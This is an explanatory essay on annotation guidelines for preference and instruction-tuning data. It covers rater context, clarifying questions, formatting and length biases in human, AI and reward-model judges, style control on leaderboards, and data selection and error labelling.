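The percentages look higher than they should because they measure the share of raters who gave the most common label for each pair of responses. With three raters, a pair scores 67% if two of them agree and 33% even if all three disagree. Raters choosing at random among A, B and a tie would average 63%. The figures obtained without context are therefore not far above chance, and an improvement of a few points is larger than it seems.

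Context also changed which model raters preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 48.8% to 40.2%. When both the raters and the models had context, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 52.8% to 33.0%. The ranking of Gemma and Jamba also reversed.

When only the raters had context, people still preferred Gemini, by 50.5% to 40.9%. The human ranking flipped only when the models also had context and wrote different responses, so the flip doesn't show that the original raters had misjudged the earlier ones. GPT-4o may have made better use of the extra information. The counts are also small, because the percentages leave out queries on which the three raters all disagreed. Gemini's original lead was 40 wins to 33, which could easily be chance.

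Automatic raters gave stronger evidence that context can change the verdict on the same responses. Malaviya and colleagues had five language models judge each pair for all 1,881 queries. Without context, these raters preferred Gemini's responses by 53.0% to 39.1%. With context, they preferred GPT-4o's by 53.7% to 46.0%.

People recorded more ties when they were shown context in five of the six comparisons, whereas automatic raters almost stopped recording them. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people had less reason to prefer either response when both used the context well. That can't be the whole explanation, because ties also became more common for two pairs of models that hadn't seen the context. Perhaps raters realised that both responses had missed what the user needed.

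Finally, context reduced the share of raters' reasons that were about surface qualities by 5 to 7 percentage points. GPT-4o sorted their written explanations into those about surface qualities, such as tone, length and formatting, and those about content, such as correctness and relevance. Some of the reduction may come from these categories, because following the context counted as a content reason, and raters who had no context couldn't give it.

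### The problem of the invented user

Language models wrote the context in this experiment, so the person who typed the query may have wanted something different. For example, a label marking response A as better for someone with hypertension may be wrong for the healthy person who asked about coffee.

Raters who had context marked whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer before choosing an overall winner. Raters without context had no such checklist. A shared checklist would probably make raters agree more even if it didn't reflect what any real user wanted, so higher agreement isn't evidence that the labels came closer to real users' preferences.

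Without invented context, raters still don't know who the real user is. Each has to imagine one, they may imagine different ones, and nobody records whom they had in mind. Invented context at least states the assumption and gives every rater the same one. This is enough for testing whether a model can adapt to needs that a user has stated, because a rater can check that a recipe is vegan even if the user who asked for it is invented.

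Predictions of which response a particular service's users will prefer should draw on context from the people who wrote the prompts, but those people may not provide much. In *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of agents that look for an object from a user's ambiguous description, 89.1% of people's Korean answers to open questions had three words or fewer, while a simulated user answered at length. Real users may never supply anything like the nine or so tidy answers that came with a typical query in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment.

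Model responses also reflect assumptions about the user when a query gives no context. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default responses suited different kinds of people. It rated them as more relevant to people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings for 75 queries correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the evidence for the income result is weak. If there is such a bias, annotators who accept any reasonable reading won't correct it, because the default reading is usually reasonable.

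### Should a clarifying question beat a direct answer?

A model can also ask for context. Ouyang and colleagues' annotation guidelines list this as helpful when an instruction is "too confusing", but they don't define the term. Annotators therefore have to decide whether a clarifying question is better than an attempted answer.

Besides asking or silently guessing, a response can state an assumption and go ahead, or cover several readings at once, for example by explaining both kinds of transformer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the replies of AI research agents by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

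Automatic judges seem to prefer responses that cover several readings of an underspecified prompt over those that ask for clarification. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced about a fifth of annotators' disagreements to underspecified prompts. They had a model judge score responses to such prompts out of 10. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also examined prompts from WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. In six underspecified cases, one model had asked for clarification, and it lost five of them.

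Zhang, Wang and colleagues regard both approaches as valid and the judge as biased. Six cases are too few to show much, and the difference in average scores isn't necessarily a bias. Answering both meanings saves the user a turn when a prompt has two likely ones, but if it has ten, answering them all produces a long, mostly irrelevant response, and a short question would be better. Covering several readings also doesn't help when the user has forgotten to attach the article the prompt refers to.

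Older preference data also favoured responses without questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found questions in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones in UltraFeedback, a collection of preference labels made by AI. The longer they trained a model on these labels, the less its use of clarifying questions matched human use. They counted every kind of question, including "Would you like to know more?", so the percentages don't measure how annotators treated clarifying questions in particular.

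More recent models still seldom ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but when simply given the question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked most often, but still in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

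Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that the usual labelling procedure discourages clarifying questions. An annotator who sees only the next response is comparing a complete answer, possibly to the wrong question, with a response that contains no answer. They proposed labelling after two turns instead. The annotator replies to the clarifying question, sees the model's next response, and then judges whether the conversation gave them what they wanted.

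The procedure uses several annotators for each prompt because they may understand it differently. Suppose four people ask who won the football championship, and three mean soccer while one means American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of them, or 75%. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers everyone correctly, it satisfies all four, so asking first is rated better. If it asks and then gets American football wrong, both approaches score 75%. The direct answer is preferred in such ties, to discourage unnecessary questions.

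Models trained on these labels did 4–5% better than models trained on standard labels at giving each user the expected answer to short factual questions. In a version where the model could choose whether to ask a clarifying question, it made that choice about 3% more accurately. But the simulated annotators were given the expected answer and replied accordingly, while real people might misunderstand the question or give up. The scoring also takes little account of the user's time. If asking satisfied 76% of users and answering directly satisfied 75%, asking would score higher, even though every user would have had to answer a question.

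A guideline that always favoured clarifying questions could make a model worse at responding to requests it could already answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became best at handling the unanswerable ones but much worse at answering the rest.

It seems better to make the label depend on the prompt. According to Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary*, whether to ask depends on how much the user values speed over care and on whether one reading clearly dominates. Annotators could favour a direct answer when one reading is much more likely and a mistake would matter little, and a response covering both readings when there are two and each can be answered briefly. They could favour a clarifying question when essential material is missing or a wrong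 guess would waste a lot of work.

Annotators would first need to agree on which prompts are unclear. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two authors labelled 80 queries as clear or ambiguous and disagreed on only four, for a kappa of 0.875. This is promising, but they had designed the task themselves, and ordinary annotators might find it harder. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that a request can be ambiguous to one person and clear to another.

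A guideline also needs criteria for comparing clarifying questions. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) had computing students compare pairs of clarifying questions about vague programming requests. The criteria were how precisely a question identified the missing detail, how easily someone could use it to rewrite the request, and how well it fitted the original task. These criteria would help an annotator choose between two questions, but not between a question and an answer.

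*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) scores whole conversations automatically, with penalties for wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant ones. The penalty for an irrelevant question is divided by κ (a number between about 2 and 3) once for each of the user's relevant preferences that is still unknown, so it grows as the conversation reveals them. With κ set to 2, the penalty is 1/8 of a point when three preferences are unknown and 1/2 when only one is. Without this discount, a model would learn that making assumptions is safer than asking.

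Labelling after two turns might also make annotators less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before responding. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the responses (55 seconds on average, compared with 81). They also accepted 52% of the responses that broke a stated requirement, compared with 39% in the other group.

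People were more likely to accept a response when its mistake was on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when the mistake was elsewhere (43%). For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a suitable one that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. People may have overlooked the missed deadline more easily because the response followed the stated preference.

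These people were making decisions rather than labelling data, but annotators who answer a clarifying question before judging the result are in a similar position. They may prefer the conversation with the question partly because it made them feel understood. A guideline for two-turn labels could counter this by having annotators check the final response against every requirement in the original prompt before they choose.

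## Pairs that differ only in formatting or style

Weber-Genzel and colleagues told annotators to label two instances as equal if they differ only in formatting. In their example, both outputs list the same six synonyms, from "astonished" to "bewildered". Output A capitalises every word and separates the words with hyphens, while output B uses commas and ends with a full stop. The rule therefore evidently covers capitals and punctuation as well as layout.

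This suits a guideline for finding errors, since someone cleaning a dataset doesn't need to delete a correct list of synonyms for having hyphens in it.

### When formatting is an error

Some formatting problems count as errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues have a category for corrupted formatting, such as spaces that are missing or replaced by punctuation. One output from Super-NaturalInstructions contains "I decide togotothe tidepool", which would teach a model trained on it to run words together.

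If the instruction asks for a format, an output must follow it to be correct. If a multiple-choice question numbers its options 1 to 4 and the output is "b", the output is incorrect, even if the second option is the right one. A three-letter abbreviation is also incorrect if the instruction asked for two letters.

These invented pairs show where the boundary lies.

| Instruction | Output A | Output B | Label |
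|---|---|---|---|
| Name three primary colours. | Red, yellow, blue | Red - yellow - blue | Equal, because the change is harmless |
| Name three primary colours. | Red, yellow, blue | Redyellow.blue | A is better, because B is corrupted |
| Name three primary colours, separated by commas. | Red, yellow, blue | Red - yellow - blue | A is better, because B ignores the requested format |

The first and last rows have identical outputs, and their labels differ only because the instructions do, so annotators can't follow the output-only rule literally here either.

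The guideline doesn't mention computer code, which is harder to classify. In Python, indentation can change what a program does, so two outputs that "differ only in formatting" could be a working program and a broken one. An annotator should presumably treat the broken one as corrupted.

The dataset contains little evidence about how well annotators can apply this boundary. None of the 146 known errors from Alpaca is a formatting error. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied 64 formatting errors, but they may all come from a single task, since 64 is also the most that the researchers took from any one faulty task.

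### One full stop, two guidelines

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) treated near-identical pairs differently, by not letting annotators record a tie. They collected preference labels from crowd workers to compare methods of training on human feedback. Annotators considered whether each response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they preferred aesthetically. They then chose from four options: response 1 is better, response 1 is slightly better, and the same two for response 2.

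Both responses in a training pair came from the same model, which sometimes gave nearly the same answer twice. Dubois and colleagues told annotators to choose a "slightly better" option when two responses differed only in punctuation or by a few characters, and otherwise to use these options as little as possible. About 18% of the labels were slight preferences. The published data keep them separate from full preferences, but the researchers counted them as full preferences in their own training experiments.

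Under DONKII's rule, the responses "Paris." and "Paris" to the instruction "What is the capital of France?" are equal, so there is no preference for a model to learn from.

An AlpacaFarm annotator has to choose, and might decide that A is slightly better because it ends with a full stop. The researchers convert this to "A is better" and train a reward model on it. Its scores for the two responses, R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, imply a probability that people prefer A:

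$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. If the two scores start out equal, the recorded choice has a probability of 0.5, and training moves the scores apart as strongly as it would if response B had been "Lyon".

A single label on a pair that differs only in formatting does little harm. If annotators choose at random between "Paris." and "Paris", their labels roughly cancel out. But if 60% of them favour the full stop, the reward model's best-fitting scores for the two answers differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A difference in accuracy that split annotators 60 to 40 would produce the same gap, so the reward model cannot learn from these labels that one of the preferences was slight.

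### How much style sways judgements

AlpacaFarm's annotators preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. Training models on their labels increased the average response length from 278 characters to between 496 and 683, depending on how long training continued. The best of these models won 55% of its comparisons with an older OpenAI model, up from 44% before training.

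Dubois and colleagues say they don't know whether training made the model's answers more factually reliable. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the original model replied in one sentence that the German people did. The trained model wrote a paragraph of history that refers to "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was chancellor of Germany and never mayor of Berlin.

These percentages can't show that length or lists caused the preferences, because a longer answer often contains more useful information. Wu and Aji avoided this problem in *Style Over Substance* by having crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. The judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

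Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) isolated formatting more directly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed a single feature, such as bold text, from responses that contained it, producing 200 pairs for each feature. They then measured how often various automatic judges preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. If judges followed DONKII's rule, the win rates for bold text and lists would all be 50%.

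| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |

The biases aren't all in the same direction, as the emoji column shows. Retraining FsfairX to remove some biases strengthened its preference for lists. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues didn't run this test on people, but in almost 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena they found that winning responses were longer (192 words on average, against 160) and had more lists, bold text and exclamation marks. GPT-4's preferences for these features were generally stronger than people's, and it also favored emojis and links, which people did not.

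A reward model can learn such a bias from very few labels. The researchers removed every response with bold text or lists from a set of preference data, which left about 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on these was almost neutral about lists, preferring them 51% of the time. The researchers then added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the other was the same text without one. Adding about 100 of these pairs, or 0.14% of the data, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%.

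Slight preferences made up about 25 times as large a share of AlpacaFarm's data as those 500 pairs did of the experiment's. They probably did much less damage per label, because many weren't about formatting and they presumably didn't all favour the same style. The experiment shows what could happen if annotators had to choose between near-identical responses and most of them shared a taste for lists.

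Further training can amplify the bias, since adding a list is easier for a model than improving an answer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that the bias grew most when the model kept producing new responses during training for the reward model to judge. Even the reward model whose training data contained no bold text or lists made the language model use more of both.

### Correcting for style after the votes

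Chatbot Arena's voters have no detailed guideline to follow. LMSYS, the organisation that ran the site in 2024, therefore tried to separate style from content statistically. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the site already ranked models with the Bradley-Terry model, giving each one a strength β. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two responses:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

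Here σ is the function that converts a difference in scores to a probability, z measures the style differences and γ is how much each one matters. For length, z is based on the difference in length divided by the combined length. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02). The statistical model estimates β and γ together, so a language model that wins partly by writing long answers gets less credit for those wins.

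Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, a response that is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. The same advantage in lists would give it a win rate of about 51%. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists probably comes from their appearing in longer answers.

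The correction lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Style control can overcorrect because it adjusts for padding and useful detail alike. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make its answers longer and more often correct. The adjustment would then remove some of the credit the model deserved.

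The project, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, has kept adjusting the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added corrections for the number of emojis and how positive or negative a response sounds. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes about search models differently, so in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to uncorrected scores by default. In May 2026 Arena used the same kind of regression to correct for two other biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. The votes favoured the response on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies.

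Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, based on comparisons that people make while using a chat application. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, with ties included in the remainder. People also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, though probably not because they liked waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a delay with careful thought, or that some unmeasured factor may explain the preference. Similarly, a correlation between winning and length or layout doesn't establish that people value those features themselves.

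The automatic test AlpacaEval also needed a correction, because a model could raise its score by writing more. In this test, GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), as *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, uses a regression that predicts GPT-4's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length to estimate how often the model would have won if the lengths had been equal. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

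The corrected score matches the human ranking better, which is a good reason to use it, but this doesn't show that the correction removed all of the length bias. LMSYS hadn't yet introduced style control, so the human ranking also rewarded length. The correction may only have reduced GPT-4's bias toward long answers to roughly the human level.

Response length can still affect the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its responses. The paper proposes putting a length limit in the instruction. For an annotator, this turns length from a matter of style into a requirement, just as asking for commas does in the table of colours.

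### Should layout count?

DONKII's rule seems right for the six synonyms, which are easy to read with either hyphens or commas. It is less convincing for longer answers. Suppose two responses explain how to change a tyre in the same words, but one is a single block of text and the other has ten numbered steps. The numbered version would be much easier to follow while changing the tyre. An annotator who follows the rule would still label the two equal, so a reward model trained on the labels would learn nothing from this pair about when numbered steps help.

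There is some evidence that people care about layout in practice. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often left out Markdown, the markers that its application displays as headings, lists and bold text. These models tended to rank lower. When Scale AI corrected for Markdown alone, o3 rose from 9th to 5th.

But which layout is better depends on where people read the response. In a program that doesn't convert Markdown, the same response would show raw asterisks and hash signs. Annotators who are asked to judge layout should therefore see the responses as users will see them.

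A separate style label could keep this information without letting it affect judgements of content. Annotators would choose which response has the better content and, separately, which is better laid out, with ties allowed on both. The synonyms would probably be tied on both. The tyre instructions would be tied on content, but annotators would prefer the layout of the numbered steps. Developers could then decide how much weight to give layout, or use different weights for a website and a text message.

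AlpacaFarm's "slightly better" labels can't identify pairs that differ only in formatting or style, because they don't record what the difference was. One example in its guideline asks for a synonym of the verb in "I love surfing". The responses are "I hate surfing" and "I don't like surfing". Both are wrong in much the same way, so annotators may call either one slightly better, which is the same label they would give a response they preferred only for its full stop.

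Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried to separate content from style by training a reward model to give each response one score for quality and another for formatting, without asking annotators for a second label. The sum of the two scores predicts which response people prefer. Training penalises the quality score if it rises or falls with the number of bold words or list items. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard test of reward models. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists reduced the bias about as much, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

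A weakness of the formatting score is that it relies on counting. Ten bold words count the same whether they mark the steps where someone could get hurt or were picked at random, though a person answering a question about layout could tell the difference.

Separate questions may not keep the two judgements fully apart. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the scores were then averaged into a preference. ArmoRM also scores several qualities, and it showed no bias for or against lists but scored bold text higher 98% of the time. People might also think a tidy answer is more accurate, even when they can rate its tidiness separately.

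As a precaution, annotators could first judge the content from a plain version without bold text or headings, and only then see the finished layout and judge that. This wouldn't work for code or tables, where removing the layout can destroy the meaning. It would also take longer, although developers could save time by asking about layout only when the annotator has labelled the content equal.

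## Dataset properties that a single comparison cannot show

An instance can be worth including because it differs from the rest of the dataset, like a poem among addition problems. In the guideline for the Alpaca pairs, Weber-Genzel and colleagues told annotators to count two instances as equal if one is better only in relation to the full dataset, for example because it makes the instructions more grammatically varied.

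One example is a pair of arithmetic problems. Instruction A says that ten numbers have an average of 85 and asks for the average of the remaining eight after 70 and 76 are removed. The ten numbers add up to 850, so the remaining eight add up to 704 and their average is 88. Instruction B asks for the average of 85, 44 and 102, which is 77. Problems as complex as A are much rarer in Alpaca than problems like B, but annotators should still rate the two as equal.

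### What an annotator can't see

One reason for the rule is that the worse instance in a unanimous pair counted as a known error. Without the rule, an instance that gives the correct average of three numbers could count as a known error just because Alpaca has many similar problems, and a program that rightly ranked it as clean would score lower.

Annotators who see only two of 52,000 instances also cannot tell how rare either one is. A count of each problem type would help, but someone would first have to define the types. Instruction A could be counted with averages, with arithmetic in general, or in a small group of its own, and that choice would determine how rare it looks.

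Even an accurate count goes out of date. As an invented illustration, suppose that a problem type with n correct examples is worth ln(1 + n) to a dataset, so that each new example adds less than the one before. The value of one more example is then

$$\ln(2+n) - \ln(1+n) = \ln\frac{n+2}{n+1}$$

If a dataset already has 1,000 examples of a common type, one more adds about 0.001 in value. If it has only 5 examples of a rare type, one more of those adds about 0.154, roughly 150 times as much. If someone adds another 45 examples of the rare type, the next one is worth only about 0.019. Once the rare type had more than 1,000 examples, the new example of the common type would be preferred instead, although neither example had changed.

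Under the rule, an error in a rare type of instance gets the same label as one in a common type, even though repairing them adds very different amounts under the same formula. Suppose annotators find one faulty instance of each type, which leaves 5 correct examples of the rare type and 1,000 of the common one. Repairing the rare instance adds 0.154 and repairing the common one adds 0.001, so someone with limited time should repair the rare instance and could delete the common one.

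In the arithmetic example, A is rare and also harder than B. Annotators can't see that A is rare, but they can see that it takes more steps. The guideline gives no credit for difficulty, so the labels don't reflect this difference either.

*D3* (2025) describes a method for selecting instruction data that scores each instance on diversity, difficulty and dependability. Diversity compares the instance with others, difficulty measures how hard it is for the model, and dependability measures whether it is reliable in itself. An annotator comparing two instances can judge only dependability well. People can guess at difficulty, but a problem that is hard for them may be easy for the model.

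### Choosing instances for what they add

A program can take the rest of the dataset into account because it can compare every candidate with the instances it has already chosen. In *D3*, the program multiplies each candidate's three scores, adds the candidate with the highest product to the selection and then updates the diversity scores. The diversity score is the distance from the candidate to the nearest chosen instance, measured between numerical representations of the texts. An exact copy of a chosen instance therefore has a diversity score of 0 and a product of 0, however correct it is. Models trained on the 5–10% of instances that this method selected did about as well as models trained on all the data, or better.

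Other methods give each new instance less credit the more its content overlaps with the instances already selected, much as the logarithm does in the illustration. Functions with diminishing returns like these are called submodular, and *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes them as a natural framework for choosing subsets. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) combined diminishing returns with a quality score for each instance. They used this method to select 50,000 instances from the data for Tulu 3, an openly published model, and it got the best average results of the methods they compared.

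These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from variety. Han and Huang (2026) tested this in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* by removing the variety requirement from their method. The full method scores each candidate by how much putting it in a model's prompt as a worked example helps the model predict the right responses to related instructions. It then works down the ranking, skipping any candidate too similar to one already chosen, until it has selected 10% of the data.

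An AI judge compared the resulting models with a model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means a model won as often as it lost, and a score of 1.2 means its wins exceeded its losses by 20% of the test prompts.

| Training data | Model | Skipping similar instances | Not skipping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.215 | 1.155 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral 7B | 1.261 | 1.198 |
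| WizardLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.169 | 1.154 |
| WizardLM | Mistral 7B | 1.308 | 1.239 |

Skipping similar instances helped in all four cases, but most of the gain over the full dataset remained without it.

Difficulty was a poor guide to which instances helped. The hardest tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 shared 10.1% of its instances with the most helpful tenth, and two random tenths would share about 10%. Across the full rankings, difficulty and helpfulness correlated at 0.39 in Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 in WizardLM. (The paper's abstract calls the relationship negative, but these figures are positive.) An annotator who always preferred the harder of two instances would therefore choose the more helpful one somewhat more often than chance, but wouldn't reliably find the most helpful instances in the dataset.

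Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RICo*, also estimated how much each instance helped a model with other tasks. The most helpful instances in Alpaca covered varied topics and were slightly harder than average, but not the hardest. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.37 on 12 benchmarks after training on the top 15%, compared with 37.95 after training on all of Alpaca.

A random 15% of Alpaca scored 40.52, so almost half of that 5.42-point gain came from using less data rather than from careful selection. Perhaps training on too many of Alpaca's responses, which an older model wrote, made the newer model worse. The top 1%, or 520 instances, scored 42.91, nearly as much as the top 15%, which is consistent with this explanation.

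Leaving out similar instances is riskier when each one contains a different fact. Two questions about drug doses, for example, may be scored as almost identical by a similarity measure, even though a model needs both answers. Han and Huang used their method to select 30% of a collection of medical questions and answers. On one test of medical knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3% after training on the selection and 71.3% after training on everything. On another, it scored slightly higher after training on the selection, 46.0% against 44.2%.

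### Judging a whole task at once

Annotators for Super-NaturalInstructions saw every instance that differed between two versions of a task. This let them judge how widespread an error was, which a comparison of two instances can't show.

However, the 90% rule, which sets how widespread an error must be before one version counts as worse, is worded unclearly. Weber-Genzel and colleagues told annotators to disregard errors that affected less than a majority of the changed instances, which suggests a threshold of half, but then gave 90% as a guide. If 70% of the changed instances are wrong, the error affects the majority, but the two versions should probably still count as equal.

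A percentage also doesn't show how many errors there are. Suppose one task has 5 changed instances, all wrong, and another has 1,000, of which 800 are wrong. Only the first passes the threshold, although the second contains 160 times as many errors.

This strictness makes sense for a test of error-finding programs. Two of the researchers and a master's student agreed unanimously on the 17 tasks that passed. The other 438 tasks with changed outputs went into the pool of unknown quality, which the researchers left out when they scored the programs. Missing an error therefore made the test smaller but didn't corrupt it. Someone using the same guideline to clean a training set would need a lower threshold, or the 800 wrong instances would stay in.

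The high threshold also suits the way errors arise in this kind of collection. People usually build a task by converting an existing dataset with a single template, so one mistake in the template can spoil every instance. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that errors often affected a large share of a task. Average precision was 69.3% when they combined the error scores of all the instances in each task and ranked whole tasks, and 48.1% when they ranked single instances. These are different ranking problems, so the difference may overstate the benefit, but checking whole tasks seems a sensible way to look for systematic mistakes.

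### Did the errors harm a model?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ran a small experiment to see how the errors affected training. They combined the 17 faulty tasks with 100 others to make a training set of 6,985 instances, about 8% of them faulty. They trained one three-billion-parameter model on this set and another on a copy with the faulty instances replaced by corrected ones from the same tasks.

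They then tested both models on tasks that neither had seen in training, using RougeL, which measures how closely a response matches the wording and word order of a reference answer. The model trained on data with errors scored 35.7%, and the model trained on corrected data scored 35.9%. The first model even answered some instances correctly when its training data had contained a wrong answer to them.

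This result is some evidence that a model can tolerate errors in 8% of its data. It doesn't show that such errors are harmless, because the score is an average over many tasks and could hide serious damage to a few. It also doesn't show that correcting the errors helped, because with only one model of each kind, a difference of 0.2 points could be ordinary variation between training runs.

T0, a published model, was much less tolerant of errors in its training data. One template in that data asked whether two questions had the same meaning, yes or no, but by mistake its output was always empty. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave T0 a prompt in the same form, it always returned an empty response.

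The two results may differ because of how the errors were distributed. Every output for the T0 template was empty, so the model never saw a correct answer in that form. In the other experiment, the 17 faulty tasks averaged 34 known errors each, out of at most 64 instances, so many of these tasks probably contained correct instances too. The model had also learned from 100 other tasks.

If this explanation is right, the harm an error does depends on the other examples in the dataset. An annotator would label an empty output as an error whether it was an isolated slip or one of thousands from the same broken template. The errors from a broken template would matter much more, and a program could easily find them by counting the empty outputs for each template.

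Training settings can also affect which dataset looks better. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared the 1,000 curated examples from *LIMA* with the 1,000 longest in Alpaca. They trained Llama 2 7B on each set under 16 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Some combinations favoured the curated set and others favoured the long examples. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used only one combination, so a different one might have widened, removed or reversed their small difference.

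Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets under the settings that produce their best results. By that standard, they think the longest Alpaca instances were arguably better than the curated ones. This is surprisingly good for a method that requires no judgement of quality. However, GPT-4o chose the winners, and models trained on long responses may write longer answers, which AI judges often favour.

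### Can people recognise useful training data?

The most direct test of human judgement used documents for pretraining, the stage before instruction tuning. *DataComp-LM* (2024) asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge the quality of 499 randomly chosen documents. Three annotators judged each document, and all three agreed on 281. The paper then examined whether the automatic filters that matched these labels more closely also produced better training data, as measured by the performance of models trained on it. It concluded that people may not reliably identify the documents most useful for training.

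People might be better at judging instruction data than ordinary documents, because they can check whether an output answers its instruction, whereas what makes a document useful to a model is less obvious. But a correct answer can have little training value if the model can already produce it.

Yang and colleagues tested a method that has GPT-3.5 rate each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Training on the 15% of Alpaca with the highest ratings gave a benchmark average of 40.42, slightly below the 40.52 for a random selection. The ratings looked more useful when GPT-4 compared the models' responses directly. Yang and colleagues' own model scored 1.39 against the model trained on random instances, but only 1.23 against the one trained on highly rated instances. Rating instances separately may therefore have improved the model's responses in ways that the benchmarks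 didn't measure or that mainly appealed to an AI judge.

Measures of whole datasets aren't reliably better. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, tested 18 automatic measures by training models on different datasets and checking how well each measure predicted the results. None of the 17 existing measures of quality or diversity was reliable across all six subject areas. For some measures, higher scores went with worse results in certain areas.

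Their own measure scores a dataset by how closely it resembles a sample from the target subject. The scores' average correlation with training results was above 0.70 in maths, science and medicine but much weaker in finance and law. This suggests that more variety is not always better. The poem from the start of this section might add value to a general collection but would do little for a model meant to solve maths problems.

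The ratio of response length to prompt length, a property of single instances, also predicted training results. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted instances by each of four measures, including this ratio, and trained separate models on the low, middle and high groups, with about the same number of tokens in each. The ratio was the best predictor. Models trained on the high-ratio group were better at predicting unseen responses, although AI judges' ratings of the models' own answers overlapped heavily between groups.

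The model learns only from the output, so a one-letter answer to a long multiple-choice question uses many tokens but gives the model almost nothing to learn from. An annotator looking for errors has no reason to reject such an instance, because it isn't wrong.

Longer responses aren't always better. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a comparison of more than 120 datasets, found a correlation of 0.81 between average response length and results in maths, but −0.29 in programming. Which datasets worked best also depended on the model. Dataset rankings for Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3 had a correlation of 0.90 in maths but −0.32 for general abilities, where datasets that suited the older model tended to be slightly worse for the newer one. Labels for factual errors should stay valid for longer, since a miscalculated mean is wrong whichever model someone is training.

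## Subjective preferences and the rule of leniency

In the last two rules of their guideline for the Alpaca pairs, Weber-Genzel and colleagues told annotators when to call two instances equal. The subjectivity rule applies when an annotator's preference for one feels "strongly subjective". The leniency rule applies when annotators are unsure whether something is an error, or when both outputs can be interpreted as correct.

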